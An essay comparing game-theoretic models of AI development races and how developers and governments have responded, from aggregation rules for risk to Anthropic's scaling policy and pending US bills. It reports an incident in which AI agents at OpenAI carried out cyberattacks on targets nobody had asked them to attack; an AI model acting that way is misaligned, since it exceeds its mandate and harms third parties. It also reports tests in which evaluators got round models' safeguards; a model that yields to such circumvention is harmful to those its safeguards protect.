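A developer that is more careful than the least careful one can loosen its restrictions to that developer's level without adding any risk, and this improves its chance of winning. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of restriction.

At a common level x, a developer that loosens a little further gains on its rivals but also raises the risk for everyone. Its chance of winning rises at the rate (n − 1)/(n²x). The risk rises at the rate F′(x), and a catastrophe would cost the developer 1 plus the v/n it could otherwise expect from the contest. It therefore stays put if

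(1 − F) · v(n − 1)/(n²x) ≤ F′ · (1 + v/n)

Suppose the risk is proportional to x, and let p be the risk at the common level, so that xF′ = p. Multiplying by x and rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) ≥ v(n − 1)/[n(n + v)]

The right-hand side rises with v, so if the condition holds for the developer that values winning most, it holds for all of them. Take three developers with valuations of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. If all three had valuations of 0.5, they could settle at a risk of 8.7%. But the third developer will not stop at any risk below 27.6%. The other two match it, since being more careful would lose them the prize without lowering the risk. If one of those two cared even less about winning, the risk would still be 27.6%.

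This is the lowest risk possible in equilibrium, but every looser common level is also an equilibrium, including no restrictions. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in treating the best equilibrium as the natural one, though he is much less optimistic about how good it is. An islander who built a higher dyke than the others only wasted the extra effort, but a developer that shows more restraint than its rivals also gives them an advantage.

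All three developers, including the most reckless, would gain from an enforceable rule that kept the risk at zero. Each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning, and the most reckless developer's payoff would rise from 0.69 to 1.33. In the treaties that Caparrós and Finus model, the reluctant country loses by accepting a higher standard, so it wants payment. The difference comes from Polborn's assumption that the prize is fixed. If looser restrictions also made the technology more valuable to everyone, a reckless developer might object to a strict rule even if it bound all its rivals.

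### Whether more competitors mean less recklessness

Polborn claims that recklessness is highest with two developers and falls as more compete. A single developer would take no risk, because it would win the prize anyway. The table shows how the lowest equilibrium risk under competition varies with what winning is worth to the most reckless developer.

| Number of developers | Valuation 0.5 | Valuation 1 | Valuation 4 |
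|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 7.6% | 20.5% |

Adding a third developer has two effects. A small lead is less likely to win against two rivals than against one, which weakens the temptation to be less careful. But each developer also expects less from the contest, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe. The first effect is stronger only if the valuation v is below 1. At 1 the two effects cancel, and above 1 a third developer raises the risk. More generally, moving from n to n + 1 developers reduces the risk only if v is less than n² − n − 1, which is 1 for two developers, 5 for three and 11 for four.

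Polborn considers a valuation below 1 a mild assumption, because almost nobody would accept an even chance of catastrophe for any prize. That seems right for human extinction, but he also applies the model to lesser disasters, such as the rapid loss of most traditional jobs. A company might well value winning more than avoiding those.

The claim also holds the highest valuation fixed, although a newcomer may be more reckless than anyone already in the race. If each developer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the highest averages 0.67 with two developers and 0.75 with three. At those values, adding the third developer raises the risk from 11.1% to 11.8%.

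A more decisive contest is far more dangerous. Polborn raises each x in the contest formula to a power, which multiplies the right-hand side of the condition by that power. With two developers and a valuation of only 0.1, the risk is 2.3% in the lottery contest but 42% if the power is 30. At that power, a small lead nearly guarantees victory. If the contest is decisive enough, the only equilibrium has no restrictions.

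In very decisive contests, extra competitors also reduce risk less than Polborn's graph suggests, because his condition rules out gains only from small changes. For ten developers with a power of 30, it gives a risk of 21%. At that point, however, a developer could loosen by 10% and raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66%, while the risk would rise only to 23%. When larger changes must also bring no gain, the lowest equilibrium risk is about 34%, still below the 42% for two developers.

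### When a second project adds no risk

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer models two developers who each make a single decision, whether to start a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones. Going ahead is worth 1 to the developer that does it and nothing to the other. One project does expected damage of 1.5 to each developer. The table combines his payoffs for the case where the risks of two projects add up and the case where a second project adds no risk.

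| Do the risks add up? | This developer's choice | Payoff if the other abstains | Payoff if the other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Abstain | 0 | −1.5 |
| Yes | Go ahead | −0.5 | −2 |
| No | Abstain | 0 | −1.5 |
| No | Go ahead | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When the risks add up, a developer's own project always brings it a benefit of 1 and damage of 1.5, so it does best to abstain whatever the other developer does. When the risks don't add up, abstaining is best only if the other abstains. If the other goes ahead, the full damage occurs either way, so a second project brings a benefit of 1 and no further damage. Both developers going ahead is then an equilibrium, and so is both abstaining.

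The reversal comes entirely from the aggregation rule. Under the sum rule, a developer's recklessness always adds to the risk it faces, whereas under the weakest-link rule it adds nothing if a rival is at least as reckless.

Conitzer thinks the real situation is probably between the two cases. The bad equilibrium exists whenever the second project would add damage of less than 1 (two thirds of the damage the first one does), so it doesn't require the strict weakest-link rule.

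Conitzer compares the developers to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but if one lights them anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it odd that sensible people would end up in this equilibrium, and suggests that habit could lead them there. The tenants used to light tiny, harmless candles, and each still expects the other to light one now that only large candles are on sale.

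As the damage grows, a developer needs less confidence that the other will abstain before it should abstain too. It needs to be at least two thirds sure if the damage is 1.5, but only 10% sure if the damage is 10.

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from deploying. In the model, which first appeared in 2025, two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. Suppose deployment costs 10 and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. A safe system is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other country. If the system is unsafe, both countries lose 1,000. The first to deploy can expect 90 − 100 − 10 = −20, and the other −100. Deploying first is better by 80, even though both countries would be better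 off if neither deployed. If the loss were 10,000 instead, the expected payoffs would be −920 and −1,000, and deploying first would still be better by 80.

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. It leads countries to deploy at an expected loss over a range of prizes he calls the "suicide region", which runs from 11 to 122 in the example. The condition he gives for the region to exist doesn't follow from his equations. When the country that comes second gets nothing, the region exists for any positive loss from ruin.

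The cost of ruin cancels because Tan compares deploying first only with coming second. He assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting can't prevent a catastrophe. If a country thinks its rival might wait too, the cost matters. When ruin costs 1,000, the country should deploy if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is above 20%. When ruin costs 10,000, that threshold rises to 92%. A higher cost of ruin therefore favours restraint, unless the country is certain that its rival will deploy.

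### Racing ahead of safety research

Developers can also change pace as they watch each other, which models with a single decision or a fixed level of restraint leave out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to a speed of 1. Safety research advances at a constant, slower speed, g. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk never falls as that lead grows. The other firm's progress does not affect the risk until it catches up. In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that has fallen behind therefore advances at full speed until it draws level.

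The result depends on how the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) compares with the profits from going faster. Suppose each unit of a firm's own progress adds 2 to its profit growth rate, each unit of its rival's progress subtracts 1, and g is ½. If both firms race instead of keeping level with safety, their profits grow faster by (2 − 1) × ½ = 0.5. A firm that keeps level with safety while its rival races gives up growth of 2 × ½ = 1. The values 0.5 and 1 divide the possible hazard rates into three regions.

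| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is permanent pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

Pacing here means keeping level with safety. The actual hazard may rise as the firms race. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to them. The table covers equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race.

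In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, as in Conitzer's case where risks are not additive. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a small leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it lets its rival catch up and 0.3448 if it races. In the lowest region, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they would not want a treaty even if someone could enforce it. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits as the harm from a disaster, so this region may include dangers that the public would find intolerable.

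Faster safety research favours pacing. If g were 0.9 in the example, the two boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the firms' lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that races secretly can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a delay between developing a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. In the lowest region, pacing is impossible whatever the delay, and in the highest it is possible with any delay. In the middle region, pacing is possible only up to a maximum delay, provided the hazard never rises above the upper boundary. In the example, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, that maximum is 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and 0.61 when it is 0.9.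 One unit is the time a racing firm takes to advance by one unit of capability. Outside evaluators who reported on firms' internal systems would in effect shorten the delay.

Faster detection doesn't always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops can't restart, and each firm suspects the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. Each would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, and quicker detection makes waiting more attractive by shortening the time to confirmation. Increasing transparency can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, then restore it once detection is fast enough.

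### When only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. It assumes that the first team to build a powerful AI ends the race, so only the winner's precautions matter and the weakest-link rule doesn't apply. Polborn assumes instead that every developer uses its own AI system to compete, and that any of these systems can cause the catastrophe.

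A reckless team can still make the winner less careful. Suppose a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, both measured from 0 to 1, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding disaster. Each team knows every team's capability and regards a rival's victory as no better than disaster. If the most capable team is 0.3 ahead of the next, the highest safety level at which it can be sure of winning is 0.3. At any higher level, the second team could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The risk of disaster is therefore 70%. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6 and still win, and the risk would fall to 40%.

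With more teams, the average gap in capability between the best two is smaller. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the gap averages one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so the average risk rises from 67% to 83%. *Racing to the precipice* also reports that information can increase the danger. If neither of two teams knew its own capability or its rival's, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk would be 50% instead of 67%.

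Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. In the example, a leader that learns it is 0.8 ahead can reduce the risk to 20%, while one that learns it is 0.1 ahead will run a risk of 90%. Emery-Xu and his colleagues also find, like Polborn, that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is decisive.

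### Well-meaning developers who misjudge the danger

A group can do something reckless even if its members all want the same outcome and have no prize to compete for. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement of whether it would do good. The most optimistic person's judgement then determines whether the action is taken.

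Suppose releasing a certain AI system would be harmful, with a value of −1. Several developers could each release it, and each estimates that value independently. The estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each developer releases the system if its estimate is positive, which happens 16% of the time.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one releases the system |
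|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

This is the weakest-link rule applied to judgement, since the system stays unreleased only if every developer holds back. Five developers who decided by majority vote would release it only 3% of the time. If they had to decide separately, each could require an estimate above about 0.8 instead of 0, which would keep the chance of release at 16%. A developer might reach a similar policy alone by asking why none of the others had already released the system. The curse is weaker if the developers tend to make the same mistakes, and ten developers with identical errors would be no more dangerous than one.

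Tan uses the same name for a different problem, in which each country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In the earlier example, suppose a country believes its system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has only an 80% chance. Coming second now has an expected payoff of −200 instead of −100, so deploying first is better by 180 instead of 80. If ruin has a payoff of −10,000, deploying first is better by 1,080. So the more a country fears catastrophe, the more it wants to deploy before its rival. Both countries can reason this way, although they can't both be right. Tan's problem arises partly because the countries want to win, whereas Bostrom and his colleagues' curse requires only independent errors.

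### Why the models disagree about extra developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that AI companies' contributions to the danger add up. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of a commercial prize, but the company counts only its share of the risk that its speed adds. When the model uses numbers taken partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

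*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms mean more danger, although an earlier paper by Polborn found the opposite. In the newer model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they put a larger share into speed when the industry's resources are split among more firms. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

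| Model | What sets the risk | Effect of another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Polborn | The least restrained developer | Lowers the risk if the prize is small enough |
| Gan | The sum of all developers' contributions | Raises it in the calculated cases |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How firms divide resources between speed and safety | Raises it |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's precautions | Can raise it |
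| Unilateralist's curse | The most optimistic judgement | Raises it |

These models differ in many ways, so it helps to change one assumption at a time. Suppose everything in Polborn's model stays the same except that the risk depends on the average looseness of all the developers' restrictions instead of the loosest. A developer's own loosening then raises the risk only 1/n as fast. For developers with equal valuations, the condition becomes

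p/(1 − p) = v(n − 1)/(n + v)

This is n times the value under the weakest-link rule, and it always rises with n. The table compares the two rules for a valuation of 0.5.

| Number of developers | Risk set by the loosest developer, best equilibrium | Risk set by the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 30.0% |

Changing only the aggregation rule can therefore reverse Polborn's result. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer that moves ahead of the others bears the full consequences of the extra risk, however many rivals it has. When risks are averaged, it bears only a fraction of those consequences, and the fraction shrinks as more developers join. The weakest-link rule is safer in this comparison, but only if the developers reach its best equilibrium. It also allows equilibria with no restrictions, which averaging rules out in these examples.

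The rule also determines whose attitudes matter. For the developers with valuations of 0.5, 0.5 and 4, both rules happen to give a risk of 27.6%. When the risk depends on the average, the two careful developers keep their restrictions much tighter than the reckless one does. If one of the careful developers lowered its valuation to 0.4, the risk would fall to 25.8% with averaging but wouldn't change under the weakest-link rule. If the reckless developer's valuation fell to 0.5, the risk would be 22.2% with averaging and 8.7% under the weakest-link rule. Under the weakest-link rule, persuading the most reckless developer to be more careful therefore reduces the risk much more than it does with averaging, while persuading only the others has no effect.

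The same difference affects how much one company can reduce the risk by slowing down. In Gan's example with three companies, a common rule that suited them all would reduce the risk from 75% to 6%. If one company followed that rule and the other two carried on as before, the risk would fall to about 61%. Gan expects the other two to slow down somewhat in response, but less than a common rule would require. If the risk depended only on the fastest company, it would stay at 75% unless the others slowed down too.

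### Minimum standards that reduce safety

A regulator could require a minimum level of safety to try to stop the least careful developer from setting the risk. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. In their model, a general-purpose developer first builds an AI system to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue.

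Suppose revenue equals the final level of safety, the companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. The general-purpose developer can then add nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the standard. The general-purpose developer's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost zero, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

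A lower standard can do more damage. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to the legal minimum, so standards just above 0.375 cut it by nearly a quarter. Standards below 0.375 have no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard lowers safety in this kind of model whenever the companies share the revenue, however they divide it.

Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. If the law requires the general-purpose developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises to 0.25. Both companies would like to promise these levels without a law, but once the general-purpose developer had done its part, the other company would gain by doing less. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

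The weak standard backfires because the specialist's safety work can replace the developer's, as under the sum rule. If the product were only as safe as the less careful company's part, a developer that did no safety work would have a product with no safety, however much the law required of the specialist.

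## How AI developers and governments have acted

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, withdrew what many people had taken as a promise to stop developing AI if it couldn't do so safely. Its reasoning resembles the weakest-link models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

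Under the weakest-link rule, a developer that pauses alone makes the world neither safer nor more dangerous. Anthropic goes further and thinks a lone pause could make things worse, because careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This claim depends on how much a leading developer's research helps everyone else, and it could be true whichever rule governs the danger.

### A promise that depends on rivals

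In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Instead of starting from strong safeguards that it could lower, Anthropic now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

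Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protection against model theft, but it lists protection against the best-equipped governments only as a recommendation for the industry. The company notes that developers under a credible common safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as potential thieves. The security each developer needs would then depend on the strongest attacker outside the regime.

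Anthropic also made promises that depend on its competitors. These promises cover "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor that has one, or soon will, can argue this strongly | Delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
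| A competitor has one, or soon will, and can't argue this | No promise to delay |

A single lax competitor near the frontier therefore releases Anthropic from any duty to wait. If five such competitors each have an independent 80% chance of making a convincing case, the chance that all five do so is only 33%. Anthropic also requires strong evidence about each competitor, so a secretive one would release it from waiting just as a careless one would. Separately, Anthropic promises to try seriously to match any better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.

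Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains the argument about the weakest protections. The policy took effect in July, and Anthropic listed it as current on 2 December. The conditions have also become less hypothetical. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said that, based on what it expects from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

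Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that promising to pause unilaterally was never a good idea. One reason is that the evidence of risk may stay unclear for years. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks outsiders would dismiss a pause in those circumstances as crying wolf. He also says the old policy put heavy pressure on staff to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous, because any other conclusion could have forced the company to stop. He allows that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm.

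Karnofsky denies that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma behave this way too, since each does best by exploiting the other's restraint. He is right only if those companies would also rather race than have everyone stop. In that case, they would care too little about the danger for any assurance about their rivals to slow them down. Anthropic's policy more hopefully describes the situation as a collective action problem, which an enforceable agreement could solve.

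Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, accept much of this defence. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. They worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing more about their risks in return, which Anthropic has promised to do.

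Other developers already had similar clauses. OpenAI said in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its own framework that year that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. If each company's care depends on the others', the same companies could settle at a high or a low level of care, like the students in the minimum-effort experiments.

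Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. This is evidence that one careful developer can lead others to take more care, though copying a policy is easier than carrying it out.

### How far apart developers are

Developers appear to differ widely in how much care they take. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has experts grade them. Its AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a low grade may reflect secrecy as well as carelessness.

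Tests of the models themselves have also found a large gap in safeguards. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting round safeguards in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The testers work for a government that sees China as a rival, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

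Leading AI developers' safeguards can fail too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some took much more work than others. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later.

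Anyone seeking dangerous help can choose the least protected model capable of giving it. That may be an open-weight model, because people can download it, run it themselves and remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and at the end of 2026 they were still some months behind the leading models. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, while the UK institute reported a range of four to eight months.

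This lag makes a careful leader's safeguards useful for a limited time. Suppose the leading developers reach a dangerous capability and guard it perfectly, and an unguarded open-weight model reaches the same capability six months later. The safeguards have delayed misuse by six months, and others can use that time to prepare defences. If the least careful developer determined everyone's protection from the start, the leaders' safeguards would have achieved nothing.

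A careful developer can be more dangerous than a careless one if its systems are more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an incident at OpenAI in which a large group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. It caused little damage, but Amodei fears that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest grades in the safety index, and they also build some of the most capable systems.

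### Thousands of flaws and few repairs

In software security, one company can strengthen part of a defence while thousands of other people are responsible for the rest. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the software flaws that its AI has found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were recorded as fixed.

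A flaw has to be found only once, and a single company with a strong model can search thousands of programs. The program's maintainer, who may be a volunteer with little time, then has to repair the flaw, and everyone who uses the program has to install the repair. Better searching therefore adds to the list of known flaws but does little to help the slowest maintainer or the most careless user.

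The backlog probably overstates the danger. Some reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws that the ledger still lists as unfixed. Attackers also ignore most flaws. The technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the 2025 total, while the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. But if that share stays the same while the number of flaws doubles, attackers exploit twice as many.

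Software owners with money and control can repair flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs. A volunteer maintainer is more like the poor country in Vicary and Sandler's model, whose rich neighbour gains by helping to build its dyke. Anthropic could help such a maintainer more by sending a tested repair with each report, or by paying for his time, than by finding more flaws in his program.

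The weakest-link rule applies only to part of this problem. A user who installs a patch protects his own computer even if his neighbour doesn't, much like Brooks's islander behind his private wall. But he is still exposed if the flaw is in a shared component whose maintainer hasn't fixed it, or if an attacker can reach him through a supplier's unpatched system.

### Proposals to slow down together

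In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps towards slower progress, each needing more participants than the one before. A developer can take the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, though some of that coordination is legally difficult without government help. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, and in November Amodei reported that they had begun work.

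Evaluators can tell others whether a developer is keeping its promises. This matters for bargains like the one in Anthropic's policy, where each company's restraint depends on evidence about its rivals, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Anthropic's proposal to slow the AI race, but he doubts that companies should police themselves. He also notes that Anthropic was winning that race. A common speed limit could protect the leader's position, so its rivals have reason to be suspicious even if the leader is sincere.

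At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which largely left the companies to police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so signatories can break it without a legal penalty, and it doesn't apply to companies that didn't sign.

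OpenAI's proposals would limit how capable models may become. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that under their plan developers would agree on the limits and need adequate safeguards before each increase.

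A common limit requires an agreed measure, which developers don't yet have. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December 2026 by publishing his company's figures for perplexity and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. A developer could then stay under the limit while its systems became more dangerous in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

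Anthropic has slowed down a little without waiting for others. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment (how reliably they behave as intended). Amodei called this a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

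Anthropic's policy never ruled out this delay, and in April the company had clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit. The delay shows that a leading company will give up some time without a matching promise from its rivals. It is too soon to know whether the rivals will also slow down or use the time to catch up.

Anthropic is willing to do much less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of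 rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed legal requirement.

### Bills in Congress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for a federal law that would apply to every frontier developer in the United States. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would limit AI self-improvement and the overall pace of progress. California, New York and the European Union already require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These publication rules expose a careless developer to criticism but don't necessarily make it reach a particular level of safety.

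By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three stronger proposals, which the publication Transformer described that month in "The strongest AI bills yet". None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What else it would do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Leave stronger state laws in force | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
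| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model | A developer might use a dangerous model internally without releasing it |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most of its measures would take 18 months to start |

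The other two proposals would also leave stronger state laws in force. Amodei wants this too, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A federal minimum would then raise standards at the least careful American developers without stopping states from requiring more. Amodei would also keep developers liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This resembles Varian's standard of due care, but complying with the new law wouldn't be enough to meet it.

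The main gap in federal regulation is foreign developers. Congress can regulate a Chinese company's sales in the United States, but it can't easily control how that company trains a model in China, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A federal law might therefore meet Anthropic's conditions for waiting with respect to American competitors, but Anthropic would still be released from its promise if a Chinese company were close to the frontier.

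Amodei argues against stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz lists three bills on chips and export controls that Amodei supports. Export controls slow foreign developers but do not make them more careful. They help while those developers remain behind, and they give American companies more room to slow down without losing their lead. But they may make China less willing to agree on common safety rules. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could warn each country about accidents in the other, but it would not require either to meet a minimum safety standard.

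## Which rule fits each part of defence against advanced AI

A hotline, a safety standard and a software patch protect people in different ways, so a single aggregation rule is unlikely to cover all defence against dangerous AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford University report with co-authors in China, Europe and the United States, sorts the work into three kinds. It places writing common safety standards under aggregate effort, its name for the sum rule. Basic safety measures and monitoring follow the weakest-link rule, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Technical breakthroughs, such as better ways of proving that software behaves as intended, follow the best-shot rule.

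The sorting has a practical purpose. Blomquist and colleagues point out that an international agreement wastes time if individual companies can do the job alone, and that pressing individual companies wastes time if the job needs coordination. But they sort by example, and someone else could sort the same tasks differently. The theory of group contests suggests five questions that help to decide:

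- Can other members make good one member's failure? If they can't, the weakest-link rule fits.
- Can the attacker choose its target? An attacker who strikes at random meets average protection, while one who can choose looks for the lowest.
- Does the harm grow with the failing member's share of resources? If a developer with 1% of the industry's computers can do only about 1% of the damage, the sum rule is closer.
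- Do failures share a cause? Ten safeguards that all fail together protect no better than one.
- Can everyone copy the best solution? If so, one success is enough, as under the best-shot rule.

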